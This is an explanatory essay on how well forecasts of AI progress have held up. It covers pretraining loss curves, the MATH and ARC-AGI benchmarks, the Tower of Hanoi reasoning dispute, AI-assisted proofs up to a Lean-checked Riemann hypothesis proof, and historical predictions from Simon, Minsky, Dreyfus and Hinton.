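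Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders, though he admitted that neural networks had already proved some of his intuitions wrong. He also thought "general intelligence" was meaningless, because an ability is only intelligent relative to a goal and an environment. Aaronson thought the idea was clear enough to worry about, because a machine that could do whatever Einstein could, but thousands of times faster, would be more capable than any person, whatever one called it. Pinker's claim that there is no single, endless scale of intelligence is compatible with a machine being better than people at nearly everything they care about.

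In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat the best chess players would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was unaware of how clueless it was. When he and a colleague asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave them a time. Such answers depended partly on how GPT-3 was prompted, since users had found in 2020 that it would reject many nonsense questions if told that it could.

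About a year later, after GPT-4 came out, Hofstadter said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines as intelligent as people were extremely far away. Now he was depressed and frightened by the thought that they would soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches. He had spent his career arguing that thought needs much more than this kind of processing, so he had good reason to look for a way to explain the results away, though his change of mind does not show how the models work.

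### OpenAI's record

For years, outsiders could only guess whether the scaling curves still held, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code and cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the probability the model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 percent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

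Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these points in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So people who said during those years that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled were mostly right. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

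AI progress continued while pretraining loss stayed flat. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, while loss was flat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

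The steep part is harder to interpret. Under the 2020 formula, a company that multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year should see its loss fall by a little less each year, so a sevenfold acceleration means something else changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research and extra computing power at once. If so, the 2026 improvement was partly a catch-up, and the new slope may not last. Some of the improvement would also have come from better methods rather than size.

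The measurements have problems too. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss even if the model is no better or worse. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss still does not predict particular abilities. Commenting on OpenAI's graph, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at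 which loss.

Current models rarely fail on prompts about fruit juice or dry cleaning, but the complaint that users can't fully trust them is still partly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice among the failures that persist. Other faults have appeared as models have taken on longer jobs. Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. The model managed other AI agents for two hours, then stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of them should use.

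## Reasoning and mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Unlike most people in the dispute over scaling, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave a figure for how large a model would have to be before it could reason. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, they estimated that a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40 percent of a new set of mathematics problems. GPT-3 had fewer than 10^12. Fifteen months later, a model with 540 billion parameters solved 50 percent of the problems.

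### A trend line for mathematics

The MATH benchmark consists of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy could pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colors.) A computer marks the final answer, which has to match exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

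The best language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with extra training on some five million mathematics exercises, got 6.9 percent. A GPT-2 one-fifteenth the size, with the same training, got 5.4 percent. The larger model therefore gained 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which is where the figure of 10^35 parameters comes from.

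Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that if the trend continued, strong scores in mathematics would require "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" and not just bigger language models.

Scores jumped in June 2022, when Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent, far more than forecasters had expected by then. Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The prompt included a few worked solutions, so Minerva wrote out its own working before it answered. Google also had it try each problem many times and took the most common answer. This helps because correct attempts reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to differ.

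| System | Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with extra mathematics exercises | 1.5 billion | 6.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one attempt | 540 billion | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common answer | 540 billion | 50.3% |

PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but scored only two points more on MATH, though unlike GPT-2 it had not been trained on MATH problems. From the smallest version of PaLM to the largest, the score rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That was faster than the 2021 trend, but at that rate reaching 40 percent would still have taken more than 10^19 parameters. The conditional claim therefore looks right, since nobody could have afforded to solve MATH through size alone.

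"Breakthroughs" was probably too strong a word for the changes behind this improvement. More mathematical text, worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote were all fairly simple ideas, and the 2021 paper had already reported that its practice exercises helped as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. Size also mattered much more with these changes. A Minerva with 8 billion parameters got 14.1 percent on a single attempt, so accuracy rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size between that model and the larger version, eight times the slope of 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured their slope under one way of training and prompting, and it did not predict results well once Google changed both.

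The researchers also found that GPT-2's score fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent when it wrote out a solution before answering. They suspected that an early mistake caused the later steps to go wrong, and thought that writing out the steps might start to help once models made fewer mistakes. Later models did benefit from it. Reasoning models depend on written steps, and the first of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 94.8 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems in September 2024.

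### ARC-AGI and the price of a puzzle

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, argued that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. He introduced a set of puzzles to measure this, now called ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that people could solve all of them, but that existing machine learning, including deep learning, could not "meaningfully" approach them.

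Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it. This invented example has the same form, with B for blue, R for red and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

B B B .   B B B .    B B B .   B B B .    B B B B . B B B
B . B .   B R B .    B . B .   B . B .    B . . B . B . .
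B B B .   B B B .    B . B .   B . B .    B B B B . B B B
```

In the first example, the empty cell inside the blue ring turns red. In the second, the blue shape is open at the bottom and nothing changes. The rule is to colour red any cells that blue completely surrounds, so the two cells inside the left-hand shape in the test turn red and the right-hand shape stays as it is. The solver needs no knowledge of the world beyond basic ideas such as "inside". Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising earlier solutions does not help much.

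Language models did very badly on the puzzles for years. In June 2024 Chollet launched a prize of more than $1 million with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, and explained his reasons in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. The interview's title also included the claim that "LLMs won't lead to AGI". LLMs are large language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn whatever a person can. At the time, the best AI of any kind solved 34 percent of the puzzles, and most people could solve 84 percent, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

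Six months later, OpenAI let Chollet's organisation test a new reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave these results:

| System | Year | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | not given |
| o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

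The costs are estimates that ARC Prize later revised using the price of a related model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 was not yet cheaper than people. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the format. The version that OpenAI sold from April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC AGI* calls the earlier one o3-preview.

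Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He also argued that it supported his view, because nobody could have achieved it by spending more on GPT-4. Simple programs that tried many possible rules had scored up to 50 percent years earlier, while GPT-4 scored close to zero. His narrow claim, that the scaling of 2019 to 2023 would not solve ARC, held up well, but the broader claim that language models were a dead end did not, since o3 is a language model with further training. Chollet suggested that o3 might be more than a language model, searching through many lines of reasoning and using a second model to judge them, but he acknowledged that this was speculation.

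In 2025 ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, with the same format and harder rules. The annual contest requires programs to run without internet access on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the new version rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, using a freely available language model compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model write small programs that transform the grids, and run them to see whether they work. Chollet had long recommended using a neural network to guide a search over programs, and he was right that this was a good method, though the network in this entry was a language model, a kind he had dismissed.

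ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Early scores were low, partly because the test setup didn't bring out everything the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

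By September the same choice nearly doubled a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at one reasoning-effort setting, the model scored 54.8 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. AI systems took five years to do well on the original ARC puzzles and about six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3.

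Chollet's proposed sign of general intelligence was that people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. He had never said that solving ARC would prove a machine generally intelligent. His proposed sign is reasonable, but nobody can ever be quite sure it has appeared, because someone may invent another such task later.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple tried to find out where reasoning models stop working (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They distrusted benchmarks like MATH because models may have seen the questions in training. They noted that people had done better on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, while models had done worse, which could mean the models had already seen the older problems. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make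 harder one step at a time.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves required, then

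M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, and only the length grows.

The models had to write out every move without using any other software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

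The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

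Lawsen objected that on the Tower of Hanoi, models ran out of room for their answers or stopped because they expected to run out. He first put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred, but he had assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, which the models did not do. At ten tokens, or pieces of text, per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, and Lawsen corrected the figure. He then argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

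Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a few trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move without running code. The program is also a standard exercise that was very likely in their training data.

Apple's researchers removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of their paper. They convincingly answered the objection that the models had failed because they ran out of space to write their solutions. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before space could run out. The models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

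Small errors that add up over many moves explain some of the collapse, but not all of it. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of completing 31 moves, but only an 8 percent chance of completing 255. The models evidently also made more errors per move on bigger towers. A model that goes wrong about once every 40 moves should complete 31 moves less than half the time, yet Claude was nearly perfect at that length. Claude also failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it had lasted for more than 100 moves with ten.

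Later tests supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long. It still struggled from about eight disks, which is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the cause. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without progress. In River Crossing, by contrast, when given only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs without trouble if the boat held four people. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 also collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at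 roughly seven or eight disks.

In November 2025, another group solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made each move a separate question for a fresh copy of a language model. They asked each question repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out replies that were badly formatted, since a model that gets the format wrong has often gone wrong elsewhere. If a single reply is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

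p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 0.99, then with a lead of three votes the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, and the whole task succeeds about a third of the time. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the whole task succeeds 99 percent of the time. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps themselves, so their system did not have to find a plan. Their result shows that people could use the same kind of model to build a system that avoided the failure Apple had measured. The narrower finding still stands that the reasoning models of 2025, working alone and without tools, could not reliably carry out a long procedure that they could describe correctly.

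### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

About six weeks after the Apple paper, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The models wrote ordinary proofs in English within the contestants' time limits. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days.

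Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model resolved an open conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

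Two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems followed, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow, and asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), counts it as the second of the seven to be solved, after the Poincaré conjecture, which the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman proved without AI in the early 2000s.

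The third was the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one straight line in the complex plane. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There is a standard estimate for the number of primes below x, and the hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

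√x × ln x / 8π

There are about 455 million primes below ten billion, and the formula limits the error to about 92,000. Mathematicians could already count primes up to that size directly, but now they know the formula holds however large x becomes.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of a paper he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel confirms that it does.

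The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. The 凤凰网 article describes how the checkers answered them:

- **Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis?** Alpöge had used the version already in Mathlib, which number theorists had examined many times.
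- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did. Doing so took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and all of them got identical files.
- **Does it prove that statement, without a hidden change to a definition or an extra assumption?** The checkers wrote the statement out afresh in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched.
- **Could a fault in Lean have let a false step through?** Lean's kernel has had such faults before. Several kernels that other people had written independently therefore checked the whole proof, one of them in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

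### What people contributed

Alpöge did much more than pose the question. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, nearly all of which people had developed without AI. People also wrote Lean, Mathlib and the formal statement of the hypothesis.

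The credit is hard to divide more exactly because nobody has tried to repeat the work with a weaker mathematician or without one. The Riemann proof may also have needed more guidance than usual. OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which each came from a single prompt. For those, people chose the problem and sometimes checked the answer, but contributed little in between.

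Understanding the proof is still largely a job for people, with or without help from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why. This is a limitation of the result as mathematics, but it does not support any of the earlier predictions, which were about whether machines could solve hard problems.

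### Why checkable problems may favour AI

Mathematics has an advantage that most work lacks, which is that checking a solution is usually far easier than finding one. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem on only 1 percent of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99^n

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a more than 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. A laboratory with an automatic checker can discard the failures and announce a solution. Without a checker, it has no easy way to find the correct answers, which number about five in 500. Choosing the most common answer helps only when that answer is right, as it often was for Minerva and for the single moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

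Checking also helps in training, because reinforcement learning works only if the developer can recognise success. A computer can mark millions of competition answers or Lean proofs. For a business plan or a history essay, the reward has to come from people, who are slow and expensive, or from another model, which can be wrong. Chollet made a similar point about o3 in 2024. He guessed that it judged its lines of reasoning with another model instead of running them as programs, and warned that those judgements might fail on unfamiliar problems.

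A checker also stops errors from piling up. A 17-million-line proof would be worthless if one line in a million were wrong and nobody could tell which. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, who had written it in the traditional way. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Without AI, experts might have needed months to read it.

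The advantage is a matter of degree. Human experts marked the Olympiad proofs, which were in ordinary English, and the unit distance proof also went to human readers. Even in Lean, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which is why Buzzard's list began there. But a short statement is much easier to check than a long proof.

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles had the same advantage, since a simulator could check every move, and that many real problems can't be checked this way. The same caution applies to the successes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is overwhelming evidence that language models can reason their way to something new. It is much weaker evidence of how well they will negotiate a treaty or judge which research question is worth ten years' work, because nobody can grade a thousand attempts at either.

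## Forecasts of success that failed, and critics who were right

AI's optimists have made mistakes as large as the pessimists', and some of the best known date from the field's first years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, traced many such forecasts to their original sources and found that some were more careful than their reputation suggests and that one famous quotation may have been invented.

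### Simon and Minsky in context

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". No machine came close by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines as intelligent as people, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines are better at all of them. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast, it makes sense to give the machine the accounts and the person the ditch. The context therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines could do.

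Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The 1967 forecast was wrong, even if a generation is counted as thirty years.

The most extravagant forecast attributed to Minsky is also the least reliably sourced. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had expected an intelligent machine to take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest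 record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing this range is from 1981, so it isn't solid evidence of what he expected in 1970.

In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate for such a machine back 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later in a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people do not think by applying rules to separate facts. A good chess player, for example, first senses which part of the board matters and then works through particular moves. Programs could only work through moves, and Dreyfus pointed out that they played badly.

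In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, which delighted AI researchers. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that no program would beat him. His wording supports this, but his argument gave readers good reason to expect that searching through moves would not get far. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching through moves at enormous speed. Go supports his argument better, since AlphaGo needed a neural network to pick out the promising moves.

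After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", though he had previously suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right. He admits that he can't know how the report would have struck him without hindsight. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered the report, and that those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus's wording made the report easier to misrepresent, because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages show, he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time.

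His central claim was that hand-written rules would not produce common sense, because every rule needs further rules about when it applies. This claim has held up well. Starting in 1984, people on Douglas Lenat's Cyc project wrote down everyday facts and rules, eventually millions of them, without producing a program that had common sense.

Systems that learn from examples later did much better. Their success supports Dreyfus's criticism of the earlier method, since nobody gave them rules about fruit juice or door frames. A neural network also follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and Dreyfus was criticizing rules about the world. However, these systems refute his statements about digital computers if those are taken literally, because they run on digital computers.

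In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were sympathetic to neural networks but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they answer most everyday questions sensibly. They may still generalise differently from people, so the claim may still be strictly true, but useful common sense has turned out to depend much less on a body than the essay implied.

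### The Lighthill report and expert systems

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI for the British government's Science Research Council. One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot chooses among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans and ten billion times as many twenty-step plans. A program that does well with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a real room. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Mitchell, an American military study was just as negative, and funding fell sharply in both countries.

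British researchers then had little money with which to prove Lighthill wrong, but American laboratories had more and ran into the same problem. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, its methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

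These systems were useful but brittle. In a standard example, someone describes a rusty car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, and it diagnoses measles, because nobody wrote a rule that patients are people. Mitchell explains that specialists use a lot of common sense without noticing, so they don't mention it to the person writing the rules.

Some of the clearest warnings came from inside the field. At a 1984 conference, the AI researcher Drew McDermott asked colleagues to imagine that in five years funding would collapse and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this an "AI Winter", and one began about five years later. According to a Fortune article from the same year as the conference, the applications in which expert systems were likely to improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few". This judgement allowed for successes like R1 and was about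 right for hand-written rules. Like Lighthill's verdict, it gave little information about programs that learn.

### Was the field always over-hyped?

Muehlhauser found that a common reason for discounting today's AI forecasts, that the field has always promised too much, fits the period from 1956 to 1973 much better than the others. Optimism about human-level machines was greatest in those years, and afterward few experts discussed them as a medium-term prospect. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

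Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than many of their contemporaries. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet on what a computer of the day could eventually do. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, was openly unconvinced and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

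Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is easy to misjudge from one quotation. Mitchell lists him among the overconfident because he said on a 1961 panel that something close to a science-fiction robot would emerge within 10 or 15 years, but Muehlhauser counts him as a sceptic. On the same panel, Shannon said that tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. Two years later he wrote that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

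Muehlhauser notes that his review was not systematic and that sceptics may have had less reason to publish their expectations. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined, 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger. He therefore declined to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the forecasts' dates. The record shows that prominent early researchers were badly over-optimistic, but it doesn't provide a standard discount for all later forecasts.

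### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose network had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading medical scans from his advice to stop training radiologists.

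Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent in a decade and that there was still a shortage. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Specialist training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2017 would have finished in about 2022 or 2023, when hospitals needed more radiologists. Jones (2026), writing that November in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, described them as still in demand.

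Hinton's five-year forecast was partly right, but it was false for radiology in general. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but it dealt with only that disease. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Most looked for a single problem in a single type of scan, and a model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that had not supplied its training data.

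His ten-year forecast came much closer. In September 2026 the research academy of the Chinese company Alibaba and several hospitals published *RADAR*, a single model that checks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen. They trained it on more than 400,000 CT scans and doctors' reports on them. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists in a test on 300 patients, and the three who beat it were all senior. The test covered one type of scan, and in normal practice doctors can usually consult the patient's history and laboratory results too. Still, Mousa's objection a year earlier, that every new question requires a new model, no longer applies to these scans.

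Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is a fair defence of his prediction but not of his advice, which depended on both the timing and the rest of a radiologist's job.

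The number of radiologists rose largely because doctors still read the scans. A popular explanation for the continued demand is that radiologists do much more than read scans, and in a 2012 study at three hospitals, reading took up only 36 percent of their time. That other work can't fully explain the demand, though. Caseloads rose by about 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If software had taken over all the reading and the other work had grown at the same rate as caseloads, hospitals would have needed 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8 times as many radiologists, a fall of a fifth.

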